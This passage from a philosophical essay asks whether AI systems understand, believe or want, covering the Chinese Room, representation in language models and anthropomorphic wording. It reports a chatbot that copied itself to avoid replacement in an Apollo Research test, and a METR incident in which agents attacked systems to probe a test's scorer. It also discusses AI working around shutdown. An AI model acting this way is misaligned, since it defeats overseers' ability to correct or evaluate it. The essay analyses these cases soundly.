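Putnam's super-Spartans case concerns whether pain behaviour is necessary for pain, while Block's case concerns whether intelligent behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. If super-Spartans can be in pain without ever showing it, a machine's failure to show a mental state does not prove that it lacks that state.

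### The Chinese Room

John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), argued against a different claim, that a computer understands if it runs the right program. Researchers at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story does not say so. Some people concluded that such programs literally understood the stories.

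Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more symbols. He matches the symbols to the rules by shape and passes back the ones the rules specify. He is answering questions about a story without knowing it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the program is.

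Many computer scientists objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle called this the systems reply. He answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. He would understand a question about hamburgers in English, but if it were asked in Chinese he would know only which shapes to produce in response.

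This answer relies on the questionable assumption that if anything in the man's head understood Chinese, the man would too. But the memorised program might give a life story and opinions quite different from the man's. An observer would then have to ascribe one set of quasi-beliefs to him when he speaks English and another when he produces Chinese, and whatever has the second set might understand things that the English speaker does not. Searle found it absurd that following rules in one's head could create a second mind. His opponents can agree that it is strange, and point out that nobody could memorise a program of that size or run it fast enough to hold a conversation.

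The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle answered that this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He also imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he handles now come from the camera and others move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Someone who thinks that symbols get their meaning from their causes can reply that Searle's ignorance doesn't matter, only how the symbols are connected to hamburgers.

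Searle held that brains are machines that think, and that a manufactured machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He objected only to the idea that a program could supply those powers.

### What each case would refute

| Case | Claim it would refute | Claim it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Block's table | A capacity for intelligent behaviour is sufficient for intelligence | The right computation is sufficient |
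| Super-Spartans | To be in pain is to behave, or be disposed to behave, as if in pain | Intelligent behaviour is sufficient for intelligence |
| Chinese Room | Running the right program is sufficient for understanding | A machine with the right causal powers could understand |

The first two cases are about behaviourism. The Chinese Room, if the argument works, also counts against behaviourism about understanding, since the room gives the right answers. But a realist about inner states can accept Block's argument and reject Searle's, on the view that Block's machine runs the wrong kind of program and that a machine running a better program might be intelligent.

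None of the cases refutes operationalism in general, because an operationalist can include examining a machine's code or scanning a brain among the procedures that give a word its meaning. Block's case does count against an operationalist whose only procedure is conversation. The cases also don't refute an operational definition openly adopted for a purpose, such as the programmer's rule about protecting the queen.

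### Which inner process?

Rejecting the table leaves open which process would be good enough. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine a simpler pair of machines that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores actual measurements, while EQUATION computes ½gt², which for 3 seconds gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 9, or 44.1 metres. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets only 76%, because its formula ignores air resistance. One scientist concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Another says that EQUATION does, because it contains the relationship between time and distance.

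On what Chen and colleagues call model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as a world model, so these accounts favour EQUATION. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what the system can do, but these can favour EQUATION too. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, only EQUATION can answer a question about 3.5 seconds. So a fair amount of what people dislike about look-up tables is a lack of ability, which a better test would reveal. Block avoided such gaps by making his table complete up to a fixed length.

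Model-based accounts also face a difficulty. If a student's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but the student keeps misapplying it, we hesitate to say that the student understands the law. An internal model that has no effect on performance does not seem to be enough for understanding, so many people will want a hybrid account that requires both a suitable model and the ability to use it.

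Some philosophers add a requirement about history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. A second Alex is so similar that talking to her would have left the system in the same internal state. If we think the therapist understands only the Alex it has talked to, then neither its inner process nor its behaviour settles whom it understands.

Others also require conscious experience. Model-based and ability-based accounts do not themselves require consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding does. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea that it does, but more recent ones have suggested that conscious imagination may be essential to some kinds of understanding. A person may know that the sun is about 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, and understand this better, or differently,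 after seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may often be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate idea of love without having loved, but the resulting idea constitutes the understanding. If so, a machine that acquired the same idea in another way would not need the experience.

### Representations in language models

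Belief gives the realist a more definite set of conditions to check, because philosophers have long argued about what makes an inner state represent anything. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2026, took five conditions from the leading theories and looked for evidence that language models meet them:

- The state carries information about what it represents. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program, which saw only the model's internal activity, could tell what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7%.
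- The state helps to cause what the system does. When the researchers altered that activity, the model changed its moves to suit the altered board.
- The system reasons with the state in ways that make sense by the standards of everyday psychology. GPT-4 judged whether an improvised object was a mop much as people do, giving weight to how somebody had made it and what for.
- The states are related to one another as the things they represent are. GPT-3, which had learned only from text, saw examples that matched shades of red to numerical colour codes and could then match shades of blue.
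- Something like natural selection produced the state. Training keeps changes to a model's weights that reduce its errors, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider similar enough to evolution.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. Because the evidence comes from several models, it is stronger evidence that language models can meet each of the five conditions than that any single model meets all of them. Goldstein and Levinstein also allow that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, and they base their case on language models meeting them to a greater degree.

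Representing something is not enough for believing it. On nearly every theory, a believer also needs dispositions to act, because a belief guides action towards what the believer wants. Interpretivists think that having a belief consists entirely in having these dispositions. Representationalists such as Fodor think a belief is an inner state with a certain content and a certain role, and part of that role is to combine with desires to produce behaviour.

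Language models show some signs of such dispositions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. One version of ChatGPT offered more after it had played the responder. Coding agents, models with access to files and other tools, divide a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They reply that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, much as Chalmers assigns quasi-beliefs to threads. They also suggest that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing them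 all. This second reply is risky unless somebody can identify the beliefs independently, since otherwise any inconsistency would count as a lie.

They conclude that language models have robust representations, but that it remains open whether the models have the dispositions needed for beliefs and desires. They reached the same conclusion in the 2024 preprint, but have since changed some of the argument. In the preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) wrote that a system with both representations and dispositions to act would have beliefs, desires and intentions. The published version omits that sentence, so it no longer claims outright that the two together are sufficient. It adds newer work that traces the steps by which a model reaches an answer, and gathers negative results, such as failures on variants of a well-known logic puzzle. It also adds the discussion of agents, with three reasons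 for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, the agents usually start each session without memories, and training may have left them with a mix of competing tendencies.

The first of these reasons seems weak. An employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it, and the desire is still hers. The third reason is more serious and bears on the same question as instability.

### Reading attitudes from the inside

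Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for a representationalist than for an interpretivist, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a language model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research programme for working out a system's propositional attitudes (states such as believing or wanting that something is so) from its computations and, where necessary, its surroundings.

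Finding out which concepts are active in a system would not be enough to establish what it believes or wants. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Finding the whole proposition would not be enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal.

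Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a "thought logger", which would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The logger could instead record only the attitudes active at the time.

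To build one, researchers need a theory of which inner states count as which attitudes. Chalmers finds two principles in most of philosophers' theories. The first is that what a state represents depends on the information it carries, so a state that occurs when a cat is nearby may represent cats. The second is that it depends on how the system uses the state, so a state that makes the system look for cats may also represent them.

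Existing methods fall well short of a thought logger. Some find only propositions that the researcher has thought of in advance, others find concepts but not whole propositions, and most are better suited to beliefs than to goals. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is not a reliable log either, because it can misdescribe or omit the process that produced the answer. Chalmers expects that developing a thought logger will take decades.

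The programme does not presuppose that AI systems have minds. Researchers can log "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it represents one temperature and aims at another. This form of the programme extends Chalmers's neutral talk of quasi-beliefs to a system's internal processes. He also describes a more ambitious form, which would use the same methods to help determine whether a system has genuine beliefs. That requires deciding what genuine belief is. He suspects that there are several notions of belief, and that some disputes about which is the real one are therefore partly verbal. A realist could therefore learn a great deal about the process from a log without learning whether it is the right process.

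### The human way and other ways

The main objection to letting the inner process decide is that people tend to take the human way of doing something for the only way. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, illustrates this with a 1989 interview in which Kasparov was asked whether a computer would ever be world champion. He called the idea ridiculous and said no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination.

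In February 1996 Kasparov played Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. In the first game it gave up a pawn for a long-term positional advantage. Kasparov had thought a computer would never make such a move, because it could not foresee the effects of changing the pawn structure. He wrote afterwards that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table". He lost that game but won the match, partly by avoiding positions that gave the machine something concrete to calculate. He concluded that he could keep beating computers for a few more years, but he lost the rematch in 1997.

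Deep Blue found such moves mainly by searching. In 1997 it examined well over 100 million positions a second (the supplement's figure of two billion seems to be much too high). If a weakened pawn structure leads to losses many moves later, a program that searches deeply enough will often find them without any feeling for pawns. The supplement calls Deep Blue's method of judging positions simple, but its designers had built in thousands of features. Still, Deep Blue played well with nothing like Kasparov's intuition and no desire to prove itself. A human player who lost both would play much worse.

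Yudkowsky and Soares say Kasparov's mistake was to imagine a human player with some parts missing and expect the machine to play as badly as that person would. People who say a language model cannot understand because it has no body, or because it only predicts words, may be making the same mistake. If they also predict that the model will fail at some task, they risk being wrong as Kasparov was.

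A realist can accept all this and still hold that a different process may be the wrong kind for understanding. Kasparov was wrong about what a machine could do, but it doesn't follow that a machine that does the same thing also understands it. Block's machine would converse as well as a person, but that would not make looking up replies a form of understanding.

Realists weaken this reply if they require a process like ours. Block, however, allowed that Martians who processed information quite differently from us could be intelligent, and objected only to processes like the table's, in which the machine works nothing out. By that standard, Deep Blue is a much better candidate for intelligence than the table. It kept track of where the pieces stood and calculated the consequences of moves that nobody had listed for it. A realist might well say that it understood something about chess positions,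 but not why anyone would care about winning.

For a language model, the realist has to name the feature that its process supposedly lacks, explain why understanding requires it, and find out whether the model lacks it. Block could skip the last step because his machine was imaginary and he had specified how it worked.

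## How a predictive shorthand turns into a claim about what exists

Suppose an office uses an AI assistant to book meeting rooms. If a room is taken, it tries another, and if nobody is free on Tuesday, it asks about Wednesday. An employee says that it wants to get meetings booked, and this lets her predict most of what it does. Later it books a room she had told it to leave free. She tells a colleague that it obviously wants bookings more than it wants to please her. He answers that it is only a program and doesn't want anything. Her first remark was a useful way to predict what the assistant does, and neither later claim follows from it.

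### Two inferences and their missing premises

Written out in full, the employee's reasoning is:

1. Supposing that the assistant wants meetings booked predicts its behaviour well.
2. If that supposition predicts something's behaviour widely and reliably, then the thing wants meetings booked.
3. So the assistant wants meetings booked.

She never stated the second step, which is interpretivism applied to a single desire. Someone who accepts that step still has to check that her predictions covered enough situations and were reliable enough. Without it, the first step shows only that this way of talking is worth keeping. A realist about inner states can also treat the successful predictions as evidence of the desire, but then needs a premise about what kind of process usually produces such behaviour.

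Her colleague's reasoning needs two extra premises:

1. "The assistant wants meetings booked" is a way of predicting the assistant.
2. Nothing wants anything unless it has an inner state of a certain kind.
3. The assistant has no such state.
4. So the assistant does not want meetings booked.

The second step is realism about inner states. The third is a factual claim about this program, and someone would have to examine the program to support it. The first step doesn't support the conclusion by itself, because a useful sentence can also be true. A woman who says that her husband wants coffee is predicting him too. A defender of the "as if" theory could replace the second and third steps with the claim that there are no desires at all, but that would also imply that her husband doesn't want coffee.

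### "They want to survive"

Public statements about AI often contain the first inference. In a July 2025 lecture, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself onto another server after learning that researchers were going to replace it. He said of such systems, "They want to survive like we do." *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, compares his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They also gave it a company email that announced the replacement and explained how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a document published by the AI company Anthropic.

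The instructions matter because they suggest a different desire. "It wants to survive" predicts that the chatbot will copy itself whatever its task, while "it wants to carry out its instructions" predicts copying only when the instructions seem to require it. A test that always includes the instruction to succeed at all costs can't distinguish between the two, just as trials with the charger always on the left couldn't show whether the robot was seeking the charger.

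When the magazine asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed. She said that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure nothing gets in the way. They disagree about what capable systems will do, and they could settle that by experiment without agreeing on what a desire is.

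The essay also contains the second inference, in a more careful form than the colleague's. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo holds that an AI could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and fall apart unless its own activity maintains them. This is a demanding version of realism about inner states, and today's language models do not meet its condition. If Di Paolo is right, Hinton was wrong to say that they want to survive as we do. But the essay then concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live and trick people to avoid being shut down, unless somebody tells them to. The claim about behaviour doesn't follow, because a model that cares about nothing could still avoid being shut down if it calculates that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task.

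### "Computers don't want"

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions, reads and writes to a memory, and produces output. Such a device can be extremely hard to understand. According to Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Fortnow warned against mistaking this difficulty for evidence of desires. He wrote that an AI's apparent pursuit of goals is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency, and that treating the AI as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

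Fortnow is right that a program's complexity is no evidence that it wants anything. But every program follows instructions, so doing so cannot show that a particular program lacks the inner state a realist requires. One program might store a description of a goal, predict the results of several actions and choose the one that comes closest to the goal, while another might print the date, and both would only be following instructions. One reader asked Fortnow whether he thought human brains did something fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, his argument would show that people have no desires either.

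The appeal to training has a similar weakness. Evolution and upbringing gave people their desires, but those desires are still their own. Fortnow could repair his argument by saying which mechanism a desire requires and showing that current models lack it.

Fortnow reported that Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that AI has desires of its own, only that we can reason about it as though it did. He objected that they later treat a superintelligent AI as having preferences and acting in its own interest. Whether this is a mistake depends on what "want" must mean for their argument to hold, a question Soares had already debated in 2023.

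### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Some people were then saying that language models had turned out not to want very much, and asking when those who had expected AI agents would change their minds. Soares replied that language models were also bad at long-horizon tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He claimed that not wanting much and being bad at these tasks were more or less the same fact. He was using "wanting" in the behaviourist sense of bringing about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In an example he adapted from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals without claiming to know how it worked.

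His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Long tasks in the real world meet obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system will succeed at such tasks only if it finds a new way towards the same target after each obstacle.
3. To do this is to want the target in the behaviourist sense.
4. The target need not be the one that the developers trained the system to pursue, or the one they asked for.
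5. For a very capable system of this kind, people who try to shut it down are one more obstacle.

Soares said he was giving even less argument for the fourth step than for the earlier ones. He compared AI systems to early humans, who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants led them to have many descendants, so until people invented birth control, aliens watching them might have thought that descendants were what humans wanted.

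Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the argument uses "want" in two senses. Suppose a user asks a language model which action would best bring about X, and the model gives good answers that take account of obstacles. Another commenter added that the user could ask again whenever something unexpected happened, which would deal with unforeseen obstacles. On Soares's definition, this arrangement wants X for as long as the user asks about X. But the user can change what it wants by asking about Y instead, and the model may help with that just as well. Christiano said that the usual arguments for danger need a want that people cannot control in this way and cannot easily test for. He thought Soares's argument got most of its force from switching between these two meanings.

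Christiano also pointed out that the language-model agents of 2023 already suggested ways around obstacles when asked. If that counts as wanting, it is hard to see why Soares agreed that they showed little of it. A defender of Soares answered that wanting comes in degrees, and that these agents had some, but much less than people do.

The same defender noted that Soares's title claimed only that the ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting, and did not mention wants that are hidden or out of control. He proposed establishing the correlation first and arguing separately about whether people could see and control what future systems want. This is a fair reading of the title and of the first three steps, although Soares had also written that success without wanting would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. It does not support the last two steps, which are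 the source of the danger.

| Claim | If "want" has the behaviourist sense | If a want must also persist when people try to change it |
|---|---|---|
| A system that succeeds at long tasks wants something | True almost by definition | Needs evidence, because the system may take a new target from each prompt |
| People cannot change its target by giving new instructions | Does not follow | True by definition |
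| Its target differs from what its developers intended | Does not follow | Does not follow, because an intended target can persist too |
| It will work around an attempt to shut it down | Follows only if it keeps its target and can cope with this obstacle | More plausible, if it can foresee the shutdown and prevent it |

None of these claims requires the system to have a desire in any deeper sense. Both columns concern what a system does when circumstances or instructions change, so an interpretivist and a realist could both accept the argument for danger, or both reject it. Fortnow's objection that computers have no desires does not refute the argument, which depends on evidence that a system keeps a target nobody intended.

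The range of the behaviour matters as well. One commenter observed that a chess program can beat almost anyone but does nothing if its opponent turns over the board. It wants checkmate in the behaviourist sense only against obstacles that are legal moves. Anyone who says that a system wants something in this sense should therefore say which obstacles it can overcome and what they are counting as the system. A model that answers one question may have no lasting target, but it has one when a program repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards a goal.

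Another commenter thought this last arrangement fairly safe because people had written and understood the program that kept the model on its task, and could read the intermediate goals as the model wrote them out. He compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager does the long-term thinking. He conceded that this reasoning would no longer hold if agents got most of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful behaviour without specifying how to achieve it. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so his reassurance is weaker now than it was in 2023.

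### From past behaviour to new situations

A want that has persisted through many tests may still not persist in an untested situation. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem in a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). Shah agreed that Dennett's stance explains what people mean by an agent, but he did not think an argument that AI is dangerous could be based on it.

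People who make such an argument usually claim that a system will do something new and terrible because it is an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" just means something that the intentional stance predicts reliably, calling the system an agent cannot explain why the stance should continue to work. All the stance's successful predictions came from situations in which humanity survived, and the argument is about one in which it does not. Shah wanted other grounds for the prediction, such as details of how the system works, measured trends, or knowledge of what a training method tends to produce.

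jbkjr replied that we can require the stance to predict new situations too, before we call anything an agent. A description that meets this requirement will probably have to match the process that causes the behaviour quite closely. So we need further assumptions about how the system is built, to explain why the stance will still work. The stance tells us what these assumptions have to explain. Shah agreed with all of this.

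The reply saves the definition but makes it harder to apply. In the office, a year of bookings would show that the assistant fits the weaker definition, but not what it will do when somebody cancels its access to the calendar. To apply the stronger definition, the employee would have to cancel the access and see what happens, or learn something about the program.

*The Road to Wanting*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how differences in mechanism affect what happens in unfamiliar situations. It begins with a rock rolling downhill. They would start to call the rock's behaviour "wantlike" if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in high ravines. The examples that follow show more and more flexible behaviour:

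- **A thermostat** keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in all sorts of weather. But if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater continuously, because it cannot notice that the heating seems to have no effect.
- **A digger wasp** drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while one wasp was inside. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he reported getting the same result forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in.
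- **A beaver** that finds a leak in its dam may be able to picture what more twigs would do. If the first twigs are rotten and break, it can probably learn to avoid twigs that look like them.

Someone who predicts a thermostat's behaviour by saying it wants the house at 72 degrees could be right all winter and wrong on the day the thermometer sticks. A similar prediction about a beaver would probably hold up better. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to how each system works inside. They say a system can cope with more kinds of trouble as it moves from fixed reactions to updating a world model and using it to search for actions that lead to some result. They compare this to the difference between a driver who has memorised a list of turns and one who knows the map.

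This reason concerns mechanism, as Shah asked, but the evidence in the supplement is fairly thin. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are speculating about beavers, and that the more flexible wasps may only have been following slightly less rigid rules. They also don't say at what point behaviour that resembles wanting becomes wanting. Someone who applies the comparison to a language model still has to find out whether the model works more like the list of turns or the map.

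### Names that assume the result

Programmers can also turn a hope into a description by the names they choose. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may mislead other people and, above all, himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding.

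One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, which he thought had caused a lot of needless excitement. He would have preferred to call it a "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". The computer runs the program the same way under either name, so the name is not evidence of intelligence.

McDermott's advice applies to dismissive names too. Calling a language model "autocomplete" gives no more evidence about its abilities than calling it a "reasoning engine". McDermott did not argue that no program could understand anything.

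### Replacing the word with its definition

Readers can use McDermott's suggestion to check an argument by replacing the mental word with its operational definition throughout and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the argument relied on some other meaning of the word, and the speaker needs to add a premise.

Take the sentence "the model understands the contract". Suppose the firm that uses the model means that it gives the right answer to 95% of the questions that lawyers typically ask about contracts of this type. Several conclusions may seem to follow:

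- **It will probably give the right date if somebody asks when the contract ends.** This follows, as long as the question is typical.
- **A lawyer can rely on a memo that uses twenty of its answers.** This does not follow. If errors are independent, the probability that all twenty answers are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.
- **It will point out that two clauses conflict, even if nobody asks.** This does not follow either, because the firm only tested answers to questions. A person who could answer the questions would often notice the conflict, so it is easy to assume that the model will too.
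- **It grasps what the client is promising to do.** Whether this follows depends on what "grasps" means. If it means answering typical questions correctly, the sentence adds nothing. If it means more, the firm needs a further premise, such as a theory of understanding or evidence about the model's internal processes.

A harder case comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In August 2026 it reported on an incident in which AI agents had attacked a company's systems during a test. METR said the agents' conduct seemed primarily "motivated" by understanding how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. In operational terms, this might mean that we can predict the agents' actions better by supposing that they were choosing actions likely to reveal how the scorer worked than by supposing that they were looking for answers.

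This version suggests that agents of this kind would keep investigating the scorer after finding the answers, and that hiding the answers better would not be enough to stop them. Evaluators could test both predictions. It does not follow that the agents were curious, knew they were doing wrong, or would behave similarly where there was no scorer. If the prediction held up widely enough, an interpretivist might say that the agents really did want to understand the scorer, but the evaluators don't need to settle that before they change the test.

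The check has limits. Many people who use a mental word have no operational definition in mind and must first produce one. Others offer a test as evidence for a property, not as the whole meaning of the word, as Feest says psychologists do. For them, a failed substitution only shows that they should explain why the test is good evidence.

In a related paper from June 2026, Adrian de Wynter concludes that researchers who discuss human-like attributes in language models need explicit criteria for measuring them (abstract in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, 2026). Otherwise, the medium in which people meet a system will influence how they interpret it. De Wynter does not argue that language models lack such attributes. For the paper, de Wynter built and trained a simple neural network inside the video game *Age of Empires II*. Such a network could in principle give the same responses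 as one on ordinary hardware, but people might interpret its behaviour quite differently.

### Does the wording change what readers believe?

Researchers have tested the effects of wording in several experiments and mostly found little or none, though critics of mental language often assume that it misleads the public. Grammar might contribute to any such effect, since verbs such as "say" can encourage readers to think that the subject of a sentence is a speaker with intentions, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

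Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and made two versions of each. Readers of one version were told that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and readers of the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of one version. The analysis included 815 people, 97 of whom read articles about the dangers of AI instead.

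Hou and colleagues compared thirteen measures, such as who was responsible when an AI caused harm, whether people would lose control of AI, and whether it would replace doctors and teachers. For each, they calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the wording has an effect than if it has none, or the reverse. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve measures and was inconclusive on the other. The evidence was weaker for language models alone. It favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, whether AI would match human teachers.

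The method could detect a change of opinion. People who read the articles about danger became less positive about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change, and less confident in safety testing. So what an article said mattered much more than whether it used words like "think". But the experiment lasted a single session, and its participants had presumably met plenty of mental language about AI before, so it cannot show what years of such language have done.

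In an earlier experiment on trust, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented sixteen AI products and arranged them in eight pairs. Each of the 954 participants saw one product of a pair described in human-like terms and the other in plainer terms, and chose between them. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the one described in human-like terms 2,544 times (51%) and the other 2,441 times (49%), a difference that could easily be chance.

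Inie and colleagues found that descriptions saying a product "knows" or "decides" did slightly better overall than plain ones. Almost all of that advantage came from the first of two rounds, which covered recommendation systems and personal assistants. It nearly disappeared in the second, which covered tutoring and shopping apps. The type of product therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the verbs.

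In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for AI in cars that differed only in whether they labeled the AI "trustworthy" or "reliable". Participants then read three stories about driving. The label made no significant difference to how much they blamed the AI in the stories or held it accountable. Average blame was 3.50 out of 5 with "trustworthy" and 3.52 with "reliable". People who had read about "trustworthy" AI rated it as more benevolent and easier to use, but each of those results depends on one survey question.

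None of these three experiments measured whether readers believed that the system had a mind, though the rating of benevolence comes closest. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, but they varied more than the wording. They based three short videos on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools for certain tasks, and a third as companions with intentions. A fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of forty mental capacities.

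People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video. Ratings were higher for cognitive capacities such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as getting tired. The researchers found a similar pattern nine months later with 604 new participants and a shorter list that included holding beliefs and having intentions. The differences were modest, and most people still rated the emotional capacities close to the bottom of the scale. Because the videos differed in content, the results do not show that mental verbs alone would have the same effect.

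The companion video increased belief but not trust. Its viewers rated their trust in the models' answers at 4.31 out of 7, lower than the 4.77 from people who saw the tool video. If people can credit a system with more of a mind and trust it less, then a null result on trust is weak evidence about whether mental language changes what readers think the system is. Researchers could test for such a change by having people read the matched articles from the experiment by Hou and colleagues and then rate the forty capacities.

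## What follows when a system passes the test

Someone who calls a system intelligent because it passed a test may mean that "intelligent" is defined as passing the test, or that passing is evidence of intelligence. If passing is the definition, nobody can dispute the conclusion, but little follows from it, as with the firm that defined "understands the contract" by answers to typical questions. If passing is evidence, much more may follow, but somebody has to show that the evidence is good.

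### What "passing is all we mean" gives up

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association had to decide what psychologists should find out about a test before publishing it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the idea of construct validity, which came out of the committee's work, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They used "construct" for an attribute that researchers suppose people have and expect to affect their test results. The question of construct validity arises whenever someone interprets a test as measuring an attribute that is not operationally defined.

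Suppose scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A researcher who reports only this has offered no interpretation to challenge. If the researcher adds that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead. Further studies can help decide between the two. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, X correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with career aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation.

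Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations. A test gains support when predictions from the network come true, and varied predictions support it more than many similar ones do.

Someone who defines "anxious" as passing test X has no rival interpretation to rule out. But they also have no basis for predicting how a student who passes will behave at a job interview, unless somebody has already compared interviews with the test. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that counsellors constantly have to predict behaviour in such situations, and that they rely on what they know about anxiety in general.

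The strict definition also makes it hard to improve a test. People first judged temperature by touch, and mercury thermometers seemed worth using because their readings roughly agreed with touch. If "hot" had meant only "hot to the touch", the thermometer would have been wrong whenever the two disagreed. Physicists came to trust the thermometer more because it gave more regular results and a theory of moving molecules explained why. That theory also lets them speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although no single procedure measures both. It connects the two measurements, as optics connects Bridgman's rod and light beam.

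A test can be partly valid. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, this suggests that at least 0.60², or 36%, of the variation reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity is then probably between 36% and 84%.

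None of this requires realism about inner states. Cronbach and Meehl did not expect most constructs to be physiological, and they allowed that some do little more than summarize how people behave. So an interpretivist can also ask whether a test is valid, meaning whether a good score predicts the rest of the behaviour that makes something a believer.

### Machines that pass for people

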